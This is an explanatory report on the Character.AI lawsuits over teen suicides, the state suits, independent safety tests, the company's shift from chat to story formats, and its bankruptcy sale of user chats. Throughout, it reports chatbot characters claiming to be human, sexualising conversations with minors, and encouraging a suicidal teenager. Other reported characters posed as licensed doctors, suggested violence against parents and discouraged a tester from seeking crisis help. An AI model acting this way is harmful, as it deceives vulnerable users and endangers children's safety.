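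In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told the US Senate what had happened and attached a court order that summarises her complaint. The judge, Anne Conway, had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true, so the summary is Garcia's version of events and not a finding.

In that version, Sewell talked to many characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mainly to two queens from *Game of Thrones*. He used invented names, and the role-play became romantic and sexual. One of the queens, Daenerys Targaryen, asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's interest. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without her.

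Within a few months Sewell was spending more time alone and had quit the basketball team. He later paid $9.99 a month for Character.AI's premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone in late February. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to, and he died shortly afterwards.

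That last exchange doesn't mention suicide, and on its own it reads like a love scene. Garcia's stronger complaint is about what happened earlier. She told the Senate that Sewell had confided suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot never told him it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person who could help. Her lawyers describe another message, sent minutes before he died, as powerful evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death. That message is blacked out in the public version of their brief, and Garcia testified that she hadn't been allowed to read it because the company called it a trade secret.

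Garcia blamed the app's design as well as the words in the chats. Characters stuttered, said "Uhm", appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Character.AI didn't verify users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and the app was rated 12 and over until August 2024. In her testimony, Garcia also cited several features that researchers associate with attachment, including memory, constant validation and possessive characters.

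The company's main defence was that the constitutional right to free speech ruled out the whole case, that Character.AI was a service and not a product, and that the company had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty to protect him. In a statement quoted by the Free Speech Center, it also said that it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide "a space that is engaging and safe".

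### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request asks whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the alleged facts were true, and doesn't weigh evidence. Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims go ahead.

A long line of earlier cases supported the company's free speech defense. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters said. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller argue on behalf of young male customers.

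But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had to explain how the two were alike. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and it wasn't clear to her that a language model's output does this in the same way. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

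Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", which left the question open for later in the case. Courthouse News overstated this conclusion by reporting it as a ruling that language models are not speech.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, he writes that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. He suspects the company avoided that question on purpose. By relying on its users' right to listen, it avoided calling itself the publisher of what its chatbots wrote, a label that could have hurt it in other cases, such as defamation suits.

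The product question mattered because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, and earlier plaintiffs who blamed a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death had lost on this point. Conway relied on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design rather than any ideas it expressed.

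Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia could sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools and the programming of characters with human mannerisms, but not over the ideas expressed in the chats. Sexual messages and remarks about suicide are content, but Conway reasoned that Sewell was exposed to them only because of the alleged design defects.

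Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" because design is a form of expression and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strong for mannerisms such as "Uhm", which are part of the dialogue, but weaker for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the characters say.

Training for engagement would be a harder case. When Ingrid the innkeeper complains that the inn gets lonely at night, the line is dialogue, but if a system chose it over a plain goodnight because it keeps people talking, that choice would look more like design. Conway didn't have to consider this, and there is no public evidence that Character.AI chose replies this way.

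On negligence, Conway found no authority for the idea that controlling its app gave the company the kind of duty a hospital has to a patient in its care. But she accepted that, if Garcia's allegations were true, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida this claim usually requires physical contact, and Garcia hadn't been present during the chats.

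Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and specialised computing to Character.AI while knowing from its own research that such chatbots were dangerous. Goldman points out that Google might later have produced evidence that the problems its researchers identified had been fixed.

### The other families

More families sued after Garcia. They accused Character.AI of contributing to mental health problems, exposing teenagers to sexual material and lacking adequate safeguards, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

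In one case, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot character based on a video game hero. Other characters, some from children's series, had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them.

*Character.AI*, a risk assessment by the American children's charity Common Sense Media, summarises two cases in which the child survived. A boy who began using the platform at 15 isolated himself, lost weight and had panic attacks. He became violent towards his parents after a character allegedly suggested killing them over limits on his screen time. In the other case, the parents of an 11-year-old girl said that characters had exposed her to sexualised conversations from about the age of nine. Common Sense Media presents much of this as fact, but no court had tested it.

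These complaints focus less on romance than Garcia's did. The nine-year-old girl shouldn't have been on the platform at all, so her case is mostly about age checks and content filters. The boy's case is closer to the problem of constant agreement, where a chatbot takes the user's side in a family quarrel.

Character.AI responded to the lawsuits by adding safety features. In late 2025 it also stopped under-18s from using open-ended chat, citing "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology.

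### The settlements

A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, and Character.AI and the families' lawyer declined to comment. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as "in principle". *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the Garcia case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

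Companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs, bad publicity and the fear of losing, so a settlement is weak evidence of fault. This settlement also came before the two sides had finished gathering evidence, which was due to end in May 2026.

The lack of a trial matters most for the question of cause. Sewell's anxiety, trouble at school and conflict with his parents could have led him to spend more time with the chatbot, the chatbot could have made those problems worse, or both. At a trial, experts could have compared his full chat history with his medical and school records, and lawyers could have cross-examined them. Goldman had also expected an appeal on the free-speech question if Conway didn't change her mind, but the case settled first.

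### Kentucky and other governments

Kentucky sued the day after the Garcia filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Character Technologies and its two founders of designing characters "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

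The state lists characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as examples. They aren't very strong evidence of the company's intentions, because users create many of the characters and a child could have made a Bluey chatbot for fun. Still, the company hosted these characters and could remove them, as it said it had done with Disney's characters after Disney complained.

Kentucky also alleges that the company called children's safety a top priority while lacking effective age verification, parental controls and adequate content filters. It says some characters gave minors mental health advice while calling themselves psychologists or doctors. It also argues that the ban on open-ended chat didn't solve the problem, since a child could get around it by giving a false birthdate.

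Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Legal Reader puts the penalties at $2,000 or more per violation. Character.AI told reporters that it was reviewing the allegations and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for minors.

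In May 2026 Pennsylvania also sued, over a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that the company's chatbots even offered a fake licence number. The case isn't specifically about children, but Sewell had also talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist. In a statement carried by News From The States, Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat has a prominent disclaimer. A disclaimer may not help much if a character insists that it is real, as Garcia and Kentucky both allege.

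By October 2026, when the company was in bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general had joined a notice asking the court to protect children in any sale. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists their concerns, which include sexualised and violent conduct and chatbots that allegedly encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. Officials from both parties widely shared these concerns, but the notice doesn't represent 40 separate investigations.

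In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of an industry study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law, though the agency can use such a study to prepare enforcement.

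### Tests of the safeguards

Researchers and journalists have also tested Character.AI themselves, which avoids relying on what families and their lawyers choose to present.

The most systematic test that Garcia cited to the Senate was *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. Its researchers talked to characters for 50 hours using accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions, followed by emotional manipulation, with 173.

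Those numbers depend on what the researchers counted as harmful and on how they behaved in the chats. An adult looking for failures will pick riskier characters than most children would, and will keep going when a conversation turns strange. A child who spends an hour on a fantasy adventure might see nothing harmful. But the accounts were registered to children, so the safeguards for minors should have prevented sexual replies even when a tester persisted.

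Common Sense Media tested the platform in early 2025, after the company had added protections for teenagers. For some testers, switching to voice mode removed those protections. The platform also relied entirely on users to give their real age. The testers saw some benefits, such as useful advice about friendship and peer pressure, but they repeatedly got dangerous advice and concluded that nobody under 18 should use the platform. Their assessment describes the kinds of failure they found but not how often each occurred.

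In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls that journalists at Futurism found "a large number" of characters devoted to suicide shortly after Garcia sued. Many were described as experts in prevention but romanticised suicide in conversation. One acted offended when a tester wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line. This is quite damning even without a count, because the company had good reason to be searching for such characters that autumn.

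### Could the company have seen it coming?

People in the field had warned about this kind of harm before Character.AI existed. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, citing company policies on safety and fairness. Some Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on AI ethics, submitted a declaration in the Garcia case that quotes a paper she co-wrote in 2020, which warned that applications built to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms".

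Shazeer co-wrote a 2022 paper on LaMDA that discussed the need to prevent harmful suggestions. A year later he told an interviewer that large companies worry about launching products "that can say anything", and that a startup could move faster. He said his attitude at Character.AI was "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

These remarks are the nearest thing to an admission in the public record, but he admitted to haste, not to knowing that children would be hurt. The early warnings were also fairly general. Google released its own LaMDA-based chatbot in March 2023, so it evidently came to think the risks were manageable, though it limited that chatbot to adults.

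A more specific warning came the same month, when a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a character on Chai. His widow shared the chats with the press. Sewell downloaded Character.AI a few weeks later. By then it was easy to foresee that a distressed user might confide in a character and get a terrible answer, and that some of those users would be teenagers on an app rated for 12-year-olds.

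After October 2024 the company could hardly claim not to know about the danger, but Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action both found serious failures in the following year.

### How common are such failures?

The lawsuits don't show how common these cases are, because nobody knows how many similar ones never reached a court. Garcia told the Senate that she had spoken to parents across the country and that her son's case was not rare, but parents with similar experiences are the ones most likely to contact her. On the other hand, many parents never see their children's chats, and most families who do find something alarming probably don't sue.

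Some users would also die by suicide even if the app had no effect on them. Suppose 2 million teenagers use a platform and 10 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is roughly the US rate for older teenagers. About 200 of the platform's users would then die by suicide each year regardless. If the platform raised the risk by 5%, there would be about 10 more deaths, and it would be very hard to tell which of the 210 were the additional ones.

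The transcripts are therefore better evidence of failure than the deaths are. A character that stays in role when a child is suicidal has failed, whether or not its reply changed what the child did next. To estimate how often this happened, someone could take a random sample from the company's logs of minors' conversations that mention suicide or self-harm, and count how many of the replies pointed the child towards help.

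## How did Character.AI and other companies move towards stories and creation?

In November 2025 Character.AI went beyond its earlier safety features and removed open-ended chat for minors. It had already begun adding video tools and a social feed. These new formats replaced private conversation for minors, while adults could use them alongside open-ended chat.

### From superintelligence to entertainment

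Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded Character.AI in November 2021, argued that it would power the adoption of "personalized superintelligence", according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They presumably saw chats with a fictional queen as an early use of a technology that would later do much more. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue.

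In late summer 2024, both founders and dozens of employees left for Google, their former employer, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI lost many of the people best placed to build a superintelligence, and it later stopped developing its own large models and adapted openly available ones instead. Not having its own models probably matters less to an entertainment company, since most users care more about a character than about who trained the model behind it.

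Karandeep Anand became chief executive of Character.AI in June 2025, according to Futurism. That year the company launched tools for animating characters and making scenes with them. In its announcement, reproduced in C# Corner's *Character.AI Launches Multi-Modal Features to Power the Future of Storytelling*, the company wrote that "a simple 1:1 text chat" was becoming something more visual and immersive. It credited the change to requests from people who write characters.

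Sacra's *Character AI pivot to short video* describes how the app turns an uploaded image, a chosen voice and written dialogue into a short animated clip. The user can then publish the clip in a feed that also shows advertisements. Someone could write Ingrid the innkeeper, animate her telling a ghost story and post the clip without ever chatting with her privately.

By October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, its lawyers were describing it to the court as an "entertainment platform".

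### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Active users averaged two hours on the platform, by the company's own figures, so the first limit would have mainly affected heavier users.

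The company also had to work out who was under 18. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes how it introduced age checks that combined its own model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company would initially estimate a user's age from the type of character they chose to talk to. Such estimates must sometimes be wrong, since people of the same age like different characters and many adults enjoy talking to cartoon ones.

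Minors could still make images and read their old chats, but they could not reply to the characters. The company promised them new ways to create videos, stories and streams.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million people, were affected. The true number of minors was probably higher, because the platform had relied on self-reported ages and children who entered a false birthdate would have counted as adults.

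Character.AI said in the announcement that it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in chats, and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Until then, the company had mostly tried to make individual replies safer, which helps only if the replies are the problem. It now conceded that the format itself might be harmful, although it did not say that it was.

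Futurism points out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research, so it is hard to tell whether the company had found evidence of harm in its own data or was acting on what others had told it. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

Anand told The New York Times that for teenagers, chatbots were "not the way for entertainment" and that there were much better ways to serve them. He didn't extend this view to adults.

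Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project and represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She asked how the company would check ages while protecting privacy, and whether it had considered the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had grown dependent on their characters. She also objected that the features behind that dependence remained in place for adults. Her clients were suing the company, so she had reason to be critical, but her last point is correct. An 18-year-old could open the app on November 26 and find the same characters, which kept their memories and still asked users not to leave.

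### How Stories works

Character.AI launched Stories, which offers structured stories instead of free conversation, on the day it removed open-ended chat for minors, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The removal took slightly longer than a day. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that it began in the United States on November 24 and then reached other countries.

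The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or lets the app generate one. The app narrates the story in illustrated segments and stops frequently for the user to make a decision. Each decision changes the plot, so the user can replay the story to reach another ending. Users can also post the result in the feed to compare endings with friends.

Suppose a teenager chooses Ingrid and a smuggler as characters, picks fantasy as the genre, and writes the premise "The pass is closed and someone is knocking." The app might show the inn in a snowstorm and offer three choices: open the door, wake the other guests, or slip out through the stable. The next scene follows from the teenager's choice. In open-ended chat, the teenager could have ignored the knocking and told Ingrid about a horrible day at school. Stories has no obvious place for that, except perhaps in the premise.

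TechRadar's reviewer, Graham Barlow, tried a ready-made story about a vampire princess who hides from the royal guards by working in a magical café. He had to choose among three options at fixed points in the plot and couldn't talk freely to the characters. He found this "a bit restrictive" and compared it to the adventure gamebooks he had read as a teenager. He advised the company to find a middle ground between three options and unrestricted chat if it wanted to win teenagers over.

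That advice shows how the company's two aims for Stories, appealing to teenagers and keeping them safe, can conflict. Its blog post, quoted in Dataconomy's *Interactive fiction replaces chatbots for minors on Character.AI* (2025), offered the format "in lieu of open-ended chat" so that teenagers could continue engaging with their favourite characters. The easiest way to make a restrictive story more appealing is to let users type more, but the more they can type, the closer the story comes to the chat it replaced.

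The company also promised that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). If it kept that promise, a teenager who had once confided in Ingrid would meet a version of her who didn't bring it up, which would weaken one of the features that make users feel known by a character. YPulse notes that safety advocates were still unconvinced.

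### Books, Series and things to buy

Character.AI added in-app purchases in early 2026, and two more story formats followed.

Character.AI launched Books on April 16. According to Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Launches Interactive Books Platform for Classic Literature*, Books opened with more than 20 titles, including *Dracula*, *Pride and Prejudice* and *Alice in Wonderland*, all from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. Users play an existing character or their own persona, and the story responds to what they do. One mode follows the original plot while adapting to their choices, and another lets them depart from it. Vasipenok (2026), in *Character.AI feature lets you step inside your favorite classic novels*, stresses the contrast with the rest of the platform, where users invent the characters and situations themselves.

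Hart wrote in *Character.AI's new Books mode turns reading into roleplay* that the company seemed to be "playing it safer". A novel supplies a setting, a cast and an ending, which open-ended chat lacks. But Books is still role-play, and the second mode gives up much of the structure that makes a novel safer. A user who leaves the plot of *Dracula* to talk at length with the count is doing something very close to what Character.AI's users had always done.

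Series, launched on July 9, is modeled on microdramas instead of novels. Microdramas are cheap, melodramatic shows filmed vertically for phones. *Character.AI's Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back* (Yildirim, 2026) traces them to China in the late 2010s and describes how producers use free scenes on TikTok to lead viewers to a dedicated app for the rest. One such app, ReelShort, had 38 million downloads in the American App Store in 2025, more than Netflix.

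Character.AI began with three animated shows: *Last Summer*, *The Nighttime Game* and *Eden Fall*. AInauten's *Character.AI wants a piece of the microdrama pie* reports that each has ten episodes of under two minutes. The first eight are free, but viewers must pay to watch the last two. An in-house studio made the shows with Hollywood writers and AI production software, and the company planned to give similar tools to its users later.

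Viewers of Character.AI's microdramas can chat with the characters after each episode, according to Vivek (2026) in *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession*. Only adults can use the chat feature, according to Feedbagel's *Character.ai launches AI-produced microdramas with interactive chat features for users 18+*. They can question the characters and role-play different storylines with them.

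A whole series lasts less than 20 minutes, about a sixth of the time that an average active user reportedly spent on the platform each day, so conversations would have to make up most of any evening spent on Series. For adults, Series therefore looks more like a way into open-ended chat than a move away from it. Viewers probably have more to say to a character they have just watched nearly die in episode eight than to an unfamiliar one in a catalogue.

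### Why did the company change?

The evidence supports several motives, and they explain different parts of the change.

The company says it imposed the ban for safety, and the best evidence for this is that the ban was costly. *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* (2025) warned that the changes could affect the profits of the company, which was already losing money when it went ahead. The company also described the ban as more conservative than what its peers were doing, which was fair. The main evidence that safety was not the only motive is that the ban came months after ParentsTogether Action and Common Sense Media had both reported serious failures.

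Lawsuits and regulators explain the timing better. The ban came a year after Garcia sued, five months after Judge Conway let most of her case proceed, and weeks after the Federal Trade Commission began its study of companion chatbots. Character.AI acknowledged that regulators influenced its decision. These pressures are hard to separate from concern for safety because the lawsuits were about safety, and a company can want both to protect children and to avoid further lawsuits.

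Advertising explains the feed and the video tools better than either motive does, because they came before the ban and were open to adults. The company introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025, and a feed of short clips is a natural place for ads. Advertisers may also prefer to appear beside a fictional story rather than in a private conversation about a divorce. But the ban worked against this motive. EMARKETER notes that it could make Generation Alpha, the children born since about 2010, harder for advertisers to reach.

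Copyright may have shaped the later formats. Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 over the use of Disney characters, and much of the platform's appeal came from user-made versions of characters owned by others. Books uses public-domain novels, and Series uses the company's own shows. Both choices avoid the problem, but the company hasn't said that copyright was the reason.

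Computing costs are a weaker explanation. Monthly computing costs fell from about $10 million in 2025 to $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. If minors had accounted for 10% of computing, in line with their share of users, cutting them off completely would have saved only about $1 million of the drop. The actual saving would have been smaller, because they could still generate images and stories. According to Bot Mutiny, chief executive Colin Adams did not count the new formats among the savings when he made his declaration to the bankruptcy court.

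Stories may not be cheap, since every segment needs an illustration as well as text. A finished episode of Series, by contrast, costs very little to show again. The company lost money on most free users' conversations, so it had good reason to want some entertainment that it didn't have to generate separately for each user. But three shows of under 20 minutes could hardly have changed its finances by October.

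### What other companies did

Other companion companies did not follow Character.AI in any consistent way.

Meta came closest to Character.AI in restricting minors' access. It had come under pressure after Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta replied that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Nolan reports that in October 2025 Meta promised controls that would let parents block all AI characters, block particular ones, or see summaries of what their children discussed with them. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. In July it added alerts that tell parents when a child talks to its AI about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*).

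Meta relied on parental oversight and paused minors' access to its characters, but it didn't replace conversation with a story format. For adults, its stated aim was still to make the characters more engaging, according to Nie and colleagues' 2026 account of how Meta trains them.

xAI went in the opposite direction. In July 2025 it added animated companions to Grok, which until then had been mainly a general assistant. A character platform was therefore adding alternatives to companionship in the same year that an assistant was adding companionship.

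Chai also stayed with chat. In December 2025, the month after Character.AI's ban, it introduced larger models, and its screen time and revenue then rose. This growth gave competitors little commercial reason to abandon chat.

MiniMax has kept Talkie, its character app, separate from its video product, as Sacra also notes. Talkie users who lose interest in chatting can make videos elsewhere, but the company doesn't need to turn one product into the other. Sacra sees a wider pattern of companion apps trying to become social content businesses. Character.AI fits this pattern well, and Linky, with its games and character marketplace, partly fits it. Chai and Replika don't obviously fit.

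Replika still offered one lasting companion when Rauh and colleagues tested it in November 2025. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has since turned to creation with Wabi, a service where people make small apps by describing them and share them with others. Wabi is a new company, so it is evidence of where one prominent founder saw an opportunity, not of a change in Replika.

Character.AI was unusual in both banning minors from chat and offering other formats in its place. It also faced unusual legal pressure, and the companies that kept chat unchanged had less reason to take the same risk.

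### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, eleven months after the ban. Chapter 11 is a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company told users that the platform would stay online during the sale but would close if nobody made a suitable offer to run it. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

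In a court application quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company said that its high costs, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to bring in enough cash. Adams wrote that Character.AI had struggled with profitability "at all times". He also reported that many employees had left because they doubted the company would survive.

None of these statements names the teen ban as a cause, though "regulatory engagement" may be a discreet reference to it, and losing 2 million users probably hurt the company. But the company was losing money long before the ban, and its advertising revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the ban. The company has not published how much of its revenue came from minors, who are less likely than adults to have a credit card but may have watched a lot of advertisements.

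The fall in users is also inconclusive. Adams put monthly users at 12 million, down from about 20 million. If his figure dates from after the ban, the 2 million known minors would account for a quarter of the fall. The rest could include minors who had lied about their age, adults who disliked the age checks, and people who thought the characters had got worse when the company switched to cheaper models. The ban may have slightly weakened a business that was already failing, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the failure.

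### Disney's bid

Disney agreed on October 13 to pay $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. Disney was the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets a minimum price before an auction.

*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to a transitional services agreement between the two companies dated September 18, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. Disney was arranging to use Character.AI's technology a year after ordering the company to stop using Disney characters.

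Disney also said it would hire most of the company's staff, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Disney did not bid for the platform or its users. Any buyer of the platform would have to run a service for millions of people, including its safety systems, without most of the employees who built it.

### The dispute over users' chats

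Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general submitted a notice to the court two days after the bankruptcy filing, as a warning but not yet an objection. They later set nine conditions for a sale. The company gave potential bidders a 48-page contract form in early November that included none of the nine, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

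On November 14, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for the platform. Its owners had registered the company in Delaware the day before. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bid covered the app, the AI models, the users' chats and the accounts with advertising networks. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the contract relied on a court order to move the chats without asking users for further consent, and that Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

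By late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the opposition. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some chats contained explicit sexual exchanges, and in others people had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, which can reveal a rough location. The buyer would also get the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged.

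The attorneys general objected that the contract would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or to delete data when users asked. They quoted the policy, which said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Somebody who told a character about an eating disorder in 2024 had little reason to expect that a three-week-old company would own the conversation. Still, privacy policies often include an exception for selling the whole business, and a buyer needs users' data to continue the service.

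The company had also tried to keep the buyer's backer secret. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder for the platform only after Character.AI identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog then dropped its objection to the choice of bidder, as did a privacy ombudsman whom the court had appointed at the states' request. The states did not drop theirs, because knowing who the buyer was did not limit what it could do with the chats.

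### The auction

The company announced the results of its auction on December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", more than three times its opening offer. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings will be entitled to buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

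The two winning bids include about $45 million in cash, which is less than Character.AI's reported debts and under 5% of its 2023 valuation. The buyer's ownership is now public, although Dent (2026) still called the buyer a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies the buyer's sole owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages.

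Character.AI disputed that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that user information had to move with it so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is reasonable, since someone who has talked to a character like Ingrid every night for two years would lose her if the chats stayed behind. But transferring those chats is also a serious risk to that person's privacy.

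The company also promised, "No accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, will be transferred". This at least partly answers the attorneys general's most serious complaint, and goes further than the terms they had objected to in November. But the promise depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The states' figure of 2.1 million minors is about 10% of US accounts, the same share the company gave when it announced the ban, and may again leave out children who registered with a false birthdate.

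Another difficulty is that some users have become adults since they used the platform. A user who was 15 in October 2023 was 18 by the time of the bankruptcy, so their account may now count as an adult's even though they wrote many of the chats as a child. The announcement doesn't cover these users or specify whether the company will delete the minors' data that stays behind.

Character.AI built Stories to keep teenagers on the platform after the ban. Under the promise, however, all its known teenage users would lose their accounts in the sale. The new owner could let minors sign up again, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

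According to Character.AI's announcement, Smirks and Pangs has expressed a commitment to the platform's existing safety and privacy standards for adults. Whether it must follow them depends on the order the judge signs. As of December 6, 2026, the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both sales around December 31.

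## Does a story format remove the causes of harm?

Replacing chat with stories prevents a harm only if chat helped cause it and stories work differently. A teenager who can't type to a character will find it hard to confide in one, so Character.AI's Stories should reduce the harm from bad replies to confessions. Stories would less clearly help someone who stays up until 3 a.m. because an invented world is more interesting than their own.

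### How the formats differ

The table compares the open-ended role-play that Character.AI withdrew from under-18s, structured stories like those in its Stories feature, and tools for making and posting clips or stories. According to TechRadar, teenagers could still use several of these tools after the ban, including the feed, animated avatars and streams.

| Feature | Open-ended role-play | Structured story | Making and sharing | Harms it affects |
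|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Every message | Mainly the premise | Scripts and captions | Dangerous or sexual replies, missed distress |
| Lasting persona | The same character every night | The cast can change with each story | The character is material for a work | Attachment, grief |
| Memory of the user | Often lasts for weeks | Needs only the choices made so far | Needs very little | Attachment, loss of privacy |
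| Addressing the user as "you" | The character talks to the user | "You" is mostly the hero | The character usually talks to an audience | Guilt, feeling responsible |
| Privacy | Private | Private unless posted | Public once posted | Secrecy, or exposure to strangers |
| Natural ending | None | The end of the plot | The finished work, though the feed continues | Lost sleep, compulsive use |

Free text contributes to the most serious harms because it lets a conversation go almost anywhere. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. One user set up a character as a parent, but it kept making the relationship sexual. Another told a character that they were underage, but it continued its sexual advances. A user who picks replies from a menu can't be drawn into answering such advances one message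 at a time. But the model still writes the scenes, so a structured story also needs content filters.

A lasting persona and memory make a character feel like someone who knows the user. In a structured story, a character only has to remember the plot, such as the hero opening a door, and not the user's life, such as an exam on Thursday. The story format probably weakens attachment without preventing it, since people also grow attached to characters in novels, who remember nothing about them.

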